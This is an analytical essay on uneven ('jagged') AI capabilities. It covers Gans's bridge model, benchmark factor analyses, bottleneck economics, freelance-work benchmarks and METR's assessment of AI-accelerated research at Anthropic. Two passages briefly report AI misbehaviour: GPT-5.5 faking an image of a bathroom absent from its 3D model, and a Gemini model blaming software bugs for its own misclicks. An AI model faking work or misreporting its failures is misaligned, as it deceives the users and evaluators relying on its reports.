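The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, asks what unevenness means for someone deciding whether to use AI. He uses "jaggedness" to mean that a model can be reliable on one task and wrong on another that looks almost the same to the user, without comparing AI with people.

His simplest example is a bridge whose pylons are alternately 2 and 8 metres apart. The pylons stand for tasks that the model has mastered, and the planks between them sag more on longer spans. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A walker who considers anything up to 6 metres safe would wrongly decide to cross if they relied on the engineer's figure.

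In the full model, tasks lie along a line. The AI has the right answers at randomly scattered points, on average λ of them per unit of length, and estimates the answers in between by drawing a straight line between neighboring points. The true answers wander unpredictably between those points, so the estimates are worst in the middle of a gap. In a gap of length X, the average squared error is X/6. A task picked at random is more likely to fall into a long gap than a short one, so the gap around it averages 2/λ, twice the average gap of 1/λ. Users therefore face an average squared error of 1/(3λ), twice the 1/(6λ) that the average gap would imply.

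A user who can't tell where the gaps are should rely on the AI only if an average error of 1/(3λ) is acceptable. A user who can see them benefits even from a poor model, by using it near the points where it is accurate and avoiding the wide gaps. The consultants who worked on the brand case would have benefited from knowing where the gaps were. Gans also shows that learning this through experience can be slow, especially when tasks differ from one another in many ways.

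This doubling of the error depends on how the testers choose their questions. If they sample tasks as users meet them, their average already includes the long gaps and is correct. Even then, users can't tell from the average which of their own tasks fall into a gap, which was the consultants' problem.

Gans argues that making models bigger doesn't make them less jagged. Twice as many pylons would halve the spans to 1 and 4 metres, and the walker would still spend 80% of the way on the longer ones. But the average span underfoot would now be 3.4 metres, within the walker's limit of 6. For anyone with a fixed tolerance for error, general improvement eventually makes a model reliable enough, even if it remains just as uneven in relative terms. This takes longest for those who can tolerate very little error, such as a hospital calculating drug doses.

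The relative unevenness stays constant because Gans assumes that a bigger model acquires new knowledge in the same random pattern as before. He treats reducing the gaps as a separate investment. Real developers both build bigger models and work on reducing gaps. If they find weak spots and train on them, the longest gaps shrink first, but if they put most of their effort into code, where progress is easy to measure, the gaps elsewhere become relatively longer.

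### Whether benchmark scores rise together

AI abilities seem more even in benchmark results, because models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different types.

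Epoch AI's capabilities index relies on this agreement. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which gives each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, then adjusts these numbers to fit the observed scores as closely as possible. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the single capability number predicts models' scores on 39 benchmarks very well.

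Researchers can look for such a common quantity with factor analysis, the method psychologists used to identify general intelligence in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 models on 10 benchmarks, and a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. The general factor in human test scores usually accounts for 40–60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

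Part of this pattern comes from the passage of time. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so scores on any two benchmarks will be correlated if the models span several years. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, measured this effect using 96 configurations of recent models that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The main factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the factor's share fell by 14.9 points, to about 60%. Models released at the same time therefore still differ mostly along one dimension.

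Zhu also tested whether benchmarks of paid work and long multi-step tasks measure something separate from academic tests, and found that they didn't form a factor of their own. When Zhu hid each benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the rest, three factors predicted slightly better than one, but one factor did better with a different family of prediction methods. A single number captures most of what these tests measure, but probably not all of it.

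The remaining unevenness may reflect companies' choices. In Epoch AI's analysis, the largest component explained about half of the variation in models' benchmark scores. A second, much weaker component distinguished models that were good at acting on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch called it "Claudiness" because the models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not also made its models exceptional at mathematics.

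Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for the main factor. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and anything that raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but companies pay to improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but tasks that no company has paid to improve would get better only in a deep world. Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, and Epoch AI considers companies' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence.

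*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that a single common factor now explains less of the variation in models' benchmark scores. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The earlier group had eight models and the later one only four, so a single unusual model could have caused much of the fall. The later models were also nearing full marks on some of these tests. Once every model scores about 95%, the remaining differences are largely noise, and the paper warns that such a benchmark is useless for factor analysis.

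Studies also disagree about how many factors there are, finding one, three and, in a study that Zhu cites, eight. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests. Nobody has yet assembled tests for AI as broad as the ones psychologists have for people. Mineault and colleagues found that few of the benchmarks published with companies' leading models in late 2025 tested the abilities they consider missing. A factor analysis can't detect a weakness that none of its benchmarks measure.

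Even a perfect correlation between benchmarks wouldn't show that abilities are evening out. Three successive models could score 1, 2 and 3 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics, and 3, 2.9 and 2.8 below it at doing laundry. Both scores rise by a constant amount from each model to the next, so they are perfectly correlated and a single factor explains all the variation in scores. Yet the gap between the two abilities grows from 4 to 5.8 standard deviations. Factor analysis doesn't detect this growing jaggedness because it compares models only with one another, not with people.

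Studies that include people do find differences between people and models. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 openly available models text versions of 13 classic psychology experiments. The models' scores varied along two dimensions, the first closely tied to model size, but larger models weren't consistently closer to people. Most models' stated confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than people's did.

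The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to place people on Epoch AI's scale and found that no single number could rank both people and models correctly, as it explains in *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026). Most people solve nearly all the ARC puzzles but do no better than chance on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while many models do the reverse. The lab therefore used four scales, three of which it could assess properly. At the end of August 2026, the best models were above every human group in scientific knowledge, including committees of experts. They had just about reached the level of skilled generalists on long computer tasks, and on abstract puzzles they had probably passed the average person but not the experts.

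These results rest on scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, so the group had to build in assumptions, such as that an expert is at least as good as a generalist at everything. Even with these assumptions, 4 of its 10 runs settled on a different solution, in which the best models were still below the average person on the puzzles. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result, published days later, made the puzzle results out of date.

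### Whether the weak abilities are catching up

Several well-known weaknesses have shrunk quickly. In 2025 Toner told an audience about a Gemini model that ran an online T-shirt shop and reported software bugs when it was actually clicking in the wrong place. Within a year Astra could complete nearly three-quarters of the tasks on a demanding test of computer use. Still, in the spring of 2026 Stanford researchers said that models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but "can't reliably tell time", as VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026) reported.

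By late 2026, Astra had almost finished the hardest tier of FrontierMath, while language models steering a simulated robot couldn't load a washing machine. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they can't answer a factual question correctly. In November it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, guessed on 59% of such questions. The figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in late October was 4%.

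The gap between 59% and 4% means that current AI can avoid frequent guessing, since one company's model has this weakness and a rival's largely lacks it. The weakness is especially serious in Gans's terms, because a model that indicates when it lacks an answer shows its users where the long spans are.

Lists of contrasts can't establish a trend, however, because people pick striking ones. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention than others. If so, embarrassing examples would keep appearing even if AI abilities were evening out. Companies also train their models on weaknesses that become famous, so the fact that an old example has disappeared is little evidence about weaknesses nobody has publicised.

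Mineault and colleagues make a more systematic comparison, based on how a model's success rate falls as coding tasks get longer. If a model were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of work, the tasks it completed 80% of the time would be 0.32 times as long as those it completed half the time. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 came close to this ratio. Every leading model from GPT-4 onwards has had a ratio of about 0.2, which is somewhat better because success falls off more gradually. For people the ratio is 0.04. If success follows a Weibull curve, a standard way to describe failures over time, current models would succeed about 3% of the time on tasks ten times as long as those they complete half the time, while people would succeed about 20% of the time.

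Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos, the length of tasks that models complete half the time grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the ratio hardly moved. Models became much less likely to make mistakes but apparently no better at recovering from them. The human figure probably exaggerates the difference, because it pools people of varying skill, which gives a flatter curve than any one person would. But the comparison between old and new models doesn't depend on the human figure, and it is the best evidence here that models' difficulty in recovering from mistakes has persisted through several years of rapid progress.

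People who expect the gaps to close often assume that AI will close them itself. Morris and colleagues think jaggedness will probably last, but they allow that an advanced enough system might teach itself the abilities it lacked. Toner expects AI to keep improving and to keep failing in important ways. She sees the opposite assumption in Aschenbrenner's chart of AI progress, which labels successive models as a preschooler, an elementary-school pupil and a smart high-school student, then extends the line to an automated researcher. A child who reaches high school can do almost everything a preschooler can, but no model has gained abilities in that order. Toner doesn't rule out that AI will eventually surpass people at everything.

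The causes she gives suggest which gaps will close first. Companies can close a gap fastest when a program can check the answers and many customers will pay, as with using a computer. Laundry is physical, but a robot's maker can at least check whether the clothes are in the machine. The work of Georgetown's grants office has no such check, the knowledge it requires is in people's heads, and an AI trained to do it would be of little use to another university.

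To test fairly whether AI abilities are evening out, researchers could draw a few hundred tasks at random from ordinary work and daily life, record how well people do them, and keep the list private. Each year, they would run the best models on the same tasks and track the lowest tenth of the results. If those results rose towards the human level, even on tasks that no company had reason to train for, Epoch AI's deep world would look much more likely.

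## Whether economic effects need general AI

If AI abilities stay uneven for years, people will still have to do the work AI can't. How soon AI brings the growth Todd and Hassabis expect will then depend on how much that work slows everything else.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose a set of company accounts takes an accountant ten hours, and AI takes over five of them at no cost. She can now finish twice as many sets in a year. If AI takes over nine of the ten hours, she can finish ten times as many. In general, if AI does a share s of the working time for nothing, people must do the rest, and no task can replace another, output per person rises by a factor of at most

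1 / (1 − s)

If AI does 50% of an accountant's work, her output can at most double. The maximum is 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%, and the limit disappears only at 100%. To reach the maximum, she must be able to fill her whole day with the work AI can't do, such as difficult phone calls, and enough clients must want accounts, which at 90% means ten times as many.

People who think large effects don't need AGI can point to the 90% case. An AI that could do 90% of all work would raise output tenfold, which takes about 116 years at the usual growth of 2% a year, while still failing at a tenth of what people do. People who defend AGI as the threshold can use the same formula. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies output by ten again, as much as the first 90% did, and automating the last 1% removes the limit altogether.

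Ethan Mollick's *The Shape of AI*, published in One Useful Thing, describes researchers who used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies. They finished in two days what would normally take about 12 work-years. But the AI couldn't open supplementary files or email other scientists for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, yet someone who knew the field still had to deal with them. If that brought the total to a month, the gain would be 144-fold, and any further gain would have to come from shortening that month.

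### When one task can replace another

The formula treats tasks like the parts of a bicycle, where extra wheels don't make up for a missing chain. Real firms have more room than that. A bank with free AI advisers might close some branches instead of finding a way to automate them, and many customers would put up with it. Economists describe this room with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ:

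Y = (Σ aᵢ · Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, and aᵢ is the weight of that task. The elasticity σ measures how readily producers switch between tasks. If one task becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, producers use about σ% less of it relative to the other. When σ is 0, they don't switch at all.

Suppose all tasks have equal weight and AI supplies a share s of them in unlimited amounts at no cost. The people who did those tasks move to the others, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − s) times as much labour. If σ is below 1, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1−σ)). When σ is 0, this reduces to the bottleneck formula. The table also shows a more modest case, in which AI makes people 100 times as fast at half of all tasks.

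| Elasticity σ | Half of tasks 100 times as fast | Half of tasks free | 90% of tasks free | 99% of tasks free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| 2 | 50.5 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 1 or more, an AI that does only half of all tasks can raise output without limit by getting better at them, so an economic explosion does not require AGI. If σ is below 1, output has a ceiling until AI can do every task. For example, if σ is 0.5 and software accounts for 2% of the work, free and unlimited software would raise output by only about 4%.

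σ also affects how close to general an AI must be. Growth of 30% a year for 20 years multiplies output by about 190. To achieve that, AI would have to take over 99.5% of all work if σ is 0. If σ is 0.5, it would need to take over about 93%, so it could still have some serious weaknesses. Both percentages are slightly too low because they ignore the cost of chips and electricity.

There is no good measurement of σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites Alwyn Young's estimate that the elasticity between capital and labour is about 0.4 to 0.5, but notes that this differs from the elasticity between tasks because firms can move tasks from people to machines when wages change. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and growth, uses a single fixed value for how well AI and human labour complement each other, and acknowledges that this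 is quite simplified because the true pattern is probably richer and will change. A fixed σ could easily be too pessimistic over long periods, because firms have a strong reason to redesign their processes to avoid a bottleneck that becomes very expensive.

### Weak links in past growth

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford call bottleneck tasks "weak links". The classic example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports Jones's main evidence that weak links matter for whole economies. The computing power on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times that of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet the American economy kept growing at about 2% a year.

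Jones and Tonetti worked out how much of past American growth came from automation. On individual tasks, machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. Automating a task brings no gain at first, because firms switch when the machine and the person cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine improves faster than the person would have. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Better machines for the tasks already automated would have helped little, because the remaining tasks would have limited growth.

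This supports the view that being able to do many tasks matters more than excelling at a few. The data are the weak point, because Jones and Tonetti got them by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms automated in which year, a method they call a "heroic measurement".

They then simulated a future in which automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of the whole business sector, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the entire economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite in about 2060. Even then, incomes explode only when AI takes over the last weak links.

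Those two results are far apart, and other estimates vary even more widely. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that estimates 0.7 points. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quotes figures from an earlier draft of Jones and Tonetti's paper, which had output 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion detectable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports that Jones's fastest scenario has growth of 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows.

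Jones's critics can accept that weak links exist. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) considered nine objections, including bottlenecks and regulation, to the idea that AI could speed up growth tenfold, and found none decisive. But they thought high confidence in such growth was unwarranted. Their argument is also about AI that can broadly substitute for human labour, and a system could meet the usual definitions of AGI without being able to do that.

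Physical work is the main reason a purely cognitive AGI might have a limited effect on output. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks, a term the economist Pascual Restrepo defines formally. A task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that task does too, or when each extra unit of it becomes infinitely valuable. People may keep doing these physical tasks while computing power is limited because automating them costs too much, but if computing power grows forever, people keep them only if no amount of it would be enough to automate them. If an AI met a purely cognitive definition of AGI but people still did a third of all work by hand, output could at most triple when tasks cannot substitute for one another (σ = 0).

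*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make its dangers arrive sooner, because breaking one link is enough to break a chain. An AI that excelled only at software could help a criminal attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### How uneven AI affects pay

Growth is only part of the economic effect, because output can rise while people earn less. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) examines how people's income changes as AI improves at the things it does badly, which is roughly the move from uneven AI towards AGI.

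In their model, every problem has two sides, which for an accountant might be tax law and knowledge of the client. Each side has a difficulty between 0 and 1, and a person or machine needs enough knowledge of both to solve the problem alone. Whoever gets stuck can consult the other, which takes some of the helper's time. The model assumes that AI is better than people on one side and worse on the other, and that computing is so plentiful that only human time is scarce.

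The outcome then depends on how people and AI work together. In what Ide and Talamàs call superadditive communication, a person and an AI can combine partial solutions. For example, the AI might contribute knowledge of tax law and the person knowledge of the client. In additive communication they can't do this, so consulting the other helps only when the one consulted could have solved the whole problem alone.

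For example, suppose people score 0.2 on tax law and 0.6 on dealing with clients, while AI scores 0.9 and 0.5. All combinations of difficulty in the two skills are equally common, and a consultation takes half as long as an attempt. People do the work and consult AI when they get stuck, because that arrangement works best. Then AI's score on dealing with clients rises to 0.58.

| How they work together | A person's income before | Income after |
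|---|---|---|
| They can join partial solutions | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Only whole solutions help | 0.27 | 0.30 |

When a person and an AI can combine partial solutions, they solve no more problems than before, because the person already handled the client side. But the AI can now earn more alone, so its time costs more and the person keeps less. When only complete solutions help, the AI can more often solve problems the person can't, and this benefit outweighs its higher price.

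Improving AI at what it already does well raises people's income whether or not partial solutions can be combined. Ide and Talamàs conclude that workers do best with deliberately uneven AI if partial solutions can be combined and people are good enough at what they do better than AI. Workers do best with AGI when partial solutions can't be combined and people are weak enough at what AI does well.

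The model assumes that all people are identical, and it doesn't show which kind of communication is common. Ide and Talamàs say that studies of human–AI teams usually don't separate the two kinds. People who have access to both halves of a solution don't always combine them. The consultants who followed GPT-4's wrong advice in 2023, for example, had the interview notes that could have corrected it.

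### Tests built from paid work

The share s is hard to observe, but several groups have tried to find out how much paid work AI can do. OpenAI's attempt, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP, with tasks based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The best models of 2025 were approaching these experts in the quality of their work, and performance had been improving roughly linearly over time.

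GDPval has been less useful for judging the models of late 2026. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes, 2026), although the company defines AGI in terms of paid work. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported a 6.2-point gain for GPT-6.2 Astra on a second version of the test, which OpenAI runs internally.

The tasks in GDPval and similar tests also leave out part of the job. They are well defined and fairly self-contained, whereas an accountant's clients, for example, rarely send everything she needs at once. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect scores on these tests to rise along with AI's usefulness, but they argue that because the tasks are so self-contained, a high score wouldn't mean AI could do a whole profession.

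The Remote Labor Index instead tests AI on whole projects that freelancers had already completed for pay (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, reports on its page *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* that the 240 projects come from 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork and include architecture, animation, data analysis and product design. The freelancers took a median of 11.5 hours per project and earned a median of $200. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and the AI passes if a reasonable client would accept its version as at least as good. The test leaves out physical work, jobs that involve dealing with clients and jobs whose results take a long time to show, so it probably overstates how much of all work AI can do.

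In October 2025 the best system, an agent called Manus, passed on 6 of the projects (2.5%). Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 passed on about 38 (15.8%), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the gain came from a better set-up. The testers raised the budget from $30 a project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and added a second agent that criticises the first one's work until it improves. The $150 budget isn't far below the median price of the human's work, whereas the bottleneck formula assumes that AI costs nothing.

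A pass rate for whole projects can greatly understate how much time AI saves. If a project had ten equal parts and AI succeeded at each one independently 83% of the time, it would complete all ten in about 16% of cases. At 69% for each part, it would complete about 2.5%. A fairly ordinary improvement on the parts could have produced a sixfold rise in finished projects, and a freelancer who repaired the failed parts would have saved most of her time even at the lower rate. This model is rough, because it implies that AI should fail more often on longer projects, and the Center for AI Safety found no such pattern. AI finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but it couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

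The results also depend on having human evaluators. When the testers tried an AI judge, it passed GPT-5.5's work on 17.9% of projects, while people had passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its 3D model didn't contain. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI is still poor at operating 3D software.

Epoch AI ran a smaller test on its own staff's work in October 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes eleven tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and answers "not yet" to whether AI could take over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking criteria on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither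 newer model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, though both topped its general capabilities index. A test at one small research organisation can't represent the economy, but it can include the context and unwritten standards that larger tests remove.

The results of these tests look inconsistent partly because Epoch gives credit for partial success and the Remote Labor Index doesn't. Tests also differ in the work they cover. In Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5% on banking, law and consulting tasks that take professionals several hours. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP, as GDPval does, because many tasks aren't worth the price of the best models. Their test covers eleven fields where they expect AI to matter most, including chip design and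 cybersecurity, and leaves out government and real estate. That is sensible for comparing expensive models, but a test used to estimate s has to include the dull work, because the bottlenecks may be there.

### What has happened in the market for freelance work

The projects in the Remote Labor Index came from Upwork freelancers, so Upwork is a good place to compare test scores with hiring. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports on a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang at the University of California, Los Angeles, that followed 49,610 freelancers and about 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, demand fell by about 7% for the kinds of work most exposed to language models. Freelancers' education, job history and client ratings also became about 7.8% less useful for predicting whom clients hired, while their hourly rates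 became more useful.

In those same months, no AI system succeeded on more than about 4% of the Remote Labor Index's projects. The two figures cover different sets of work, so the comparison is loose, but AI seems to have reduced demand without being able to do many whole jobs. A client who writes most of a brochure with ChatGPT and fixes the rest herself no longer hires a copywriter, even though ChatGPT would fail to do the whole job alone.

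Demand also moved towards other work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork from November 2026, finds that AI-related projects had larger budgets and needed more hours, and that clients combined skills in new ways. The bottleneck argument predicts this, since cheaper AI makes the remaining human work more valuable. But OpenAI benefits from that conclusion, and AI-related projects may be larger simply because they are new and ambitious.

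There is less evidence from the wider labour market. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of more than 100,000 job cuts that companies blamed on AI in the first half of 2026. That is less than 0.1% of the roughly 160 million jobs in the United States. The count could be too high if companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or too low because it leaves out firms that stopped hiring.

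### Why scores run ahead of output

Hong and colleagues at Epoch AI observe that AI keeps saturating new benchmarks while its economic impact seems to grow more slowly. They attribute this partly to how benchmarks are designed and used. Test-makers often set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones rather than to match what people can do, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. Companies also sometimes train their models for the test.

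Slow adoption could also explain the gap, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. They predict that adoption will take decades. If they are right, output would keep rising for years even if models stopped improving, because firms would still be learning to use the ones they had.

Bottlenecks would produce a jerkier pattern. Mollick points out that a single weakness can hold back a whole kind of work until somebody fixes it. Language models could summarise a book long before they could turn the summary into attractive slides, because they had to build each slide with code. Slides improved suddenly when image generators learned to produce readable text. Mollick expects more sudden improvements of this kind, although some obstacles, such as the length of clinical trials, are unrelated to AI's abilities.

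Better AI can also leave the non-computer parts of a job unchanged. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick judges Anthropic's November 2026 model to be "almost" AGI, which he defines as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. Told only to start a business, the model screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter about planned park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. But he notes that most jobs involve many tasks besides using a computer. If computer use took up 60% of working time, AI that did it perfectly and for free would multiply output by at most 2.5 when σ is 0.

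Gains from AI can also be missing from economic statistics. GDP counts what people pay for, so a student who replaces a paid tutor with a free chatbot lowers measured output even if she learns just as much. Some of the time AI appears to save is also lost when someone else has to fix the work. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Rachyl Jones, 2025) describes a survey of 1,150 American workers, 40% of whom had received low-quality AI-generated work in the previous month that somebody then had to redo. The researchers put the cost at $9 million a year for a workforce of 10,000, or $900 a worker. Sending such work may make one person look more productive without making the company more productive.

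These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions, so a large trial could distinguish between them. Researchers could recruit several hundred firms, choose at random which ones get a particular AI system first, and record the hours people spend on each step of their work. They would also count the firms' output in units such as insurance claims settled or accounts filed.

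| Explanation | What the trial would find |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks flatter AI | The system fails at the firms' own tasks, even when they resemble ones it passed in tests |
| Slow diffusion | The same system saves more time in the second year than in the first |
| Bottlenecks | Saved hours pile up at a few steps, and output jumps when a newer system can do one of them |
| Poor measurement | Firms settle more claims, but revenue and official statistics hardly change |

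The hours would also give a direct estimate of s for each occupation. Researchers could learn something about σ by observing whether firms with a persistent bottleneck accepted it or redesigned their work to avoid it.

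## Whether AI must be general to speed up AI research

AI companies face the same bottlenecks as accountancy firms, but their product is better AI, which may remove some of those bottlenecks. If AI that is good at coding and experiments but poor at much else can speed up AI research, the largest changes could begin before any system meets a strict definition of AGI, and people who wait for AGI would get their warning late. But if AI research needs nearly the whole range of human abilities, AI can't speed it up much until something close to AGI exists, and AGI is a sensible thing to watch for.

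### How the loop speeds up or slows down

AI can help find better training methods, which produce better AI that can look for further improvements. Whether this loop speeds up depends on how much research the better AI adds and how much harder the next improvement is to find.

Suppose AI does all of a company's research, and every doubling of the AI's efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the time each later doubling takes depends on how much more research it needs than the one before.

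| Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Months that successive doublings take |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 and so on |
| Twice as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 and so on |
| 2.5 times as much | 12, 15, 18.8, 23.4 and so on |

In the top row, the months never add up to more than 48, however many doublings there are, so in theory the AI becomes infinitely efficient within four years. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. They note that limits in finite systems usually slow growth long before infinity and bend the curve into an S shape. They say it is unknown at what point this would happen for AI research.

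Computing power is one such limit, because adding AI researchers doesn't add machines to run their experiments. If twice as many AI researchers sharing the same machines got only 1.4 times as much done, the top row would become 12, 12.9 and 13.8 months, and the loop would slow down instead of speeding up. Better methods ease this limit somewhat by reducing the computing each experiment needs. Some experiments also take a long time however many researchers there are, and a company that chooses the wrong direction can waste months of computing.

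This arithmetic holds even if the AI can do only AI research, so the dispute is over how many human abilities that research requires.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data, including results from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result: since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considered that figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

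Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, and few of the AI's contributions were fully autonomous. If METR is right, AI that still needs people to direct it has already sped up AI research considerably.

It is harder to say how much AI speeds up individual researchers. An earlier METR study found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The AI Futures Project cites that study and an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, whose answers averaged 4 times. Its forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo settled on 2 times for coding. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that Anthropic's report of eight times as much finished code per person per day implies a gain of more than 2 times for each researcher. By October, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated in informal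 polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because staff answered them with little effort.

Even if the staff were right, the bottleneck formula shows why the company might not move 12 times as fast. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, it has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. AI would have the same effect if it made 46% of the research process 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged. Even if AI did that 46% instantly, progress would be only about 1.8 times as fast. Any large further gain would have to come from speeding up the other 54%, such as waiting for experiments and deciding what to try.

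METR's index may also exaggerate the gain, because its tasks have answers that are easy to check. Scores on three of Epoch AI's four measures of AI ability began rising faster when reasoning models arrived. Scores on the fourth, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, didn't, possibly because companies hadn't concentrated their training on that kind of task. Reasoning models can't be the whole explanation at Anthropic, though, because METR's comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, already included their arrival.

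Outsiders would have had trouble seeing the change. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could conclude that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. METR had warned in July that capability trends are a lagging indicator of AI's contribution, because they appear only once a finished model has the new abilities.

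Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing it would risk giving others a road map for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing or data would seriously slow progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these limits had changed several times during the study, and it had little confidence in this conclusion. Readers can't check the conclusion, which largely determines which row of the table applies.

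### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

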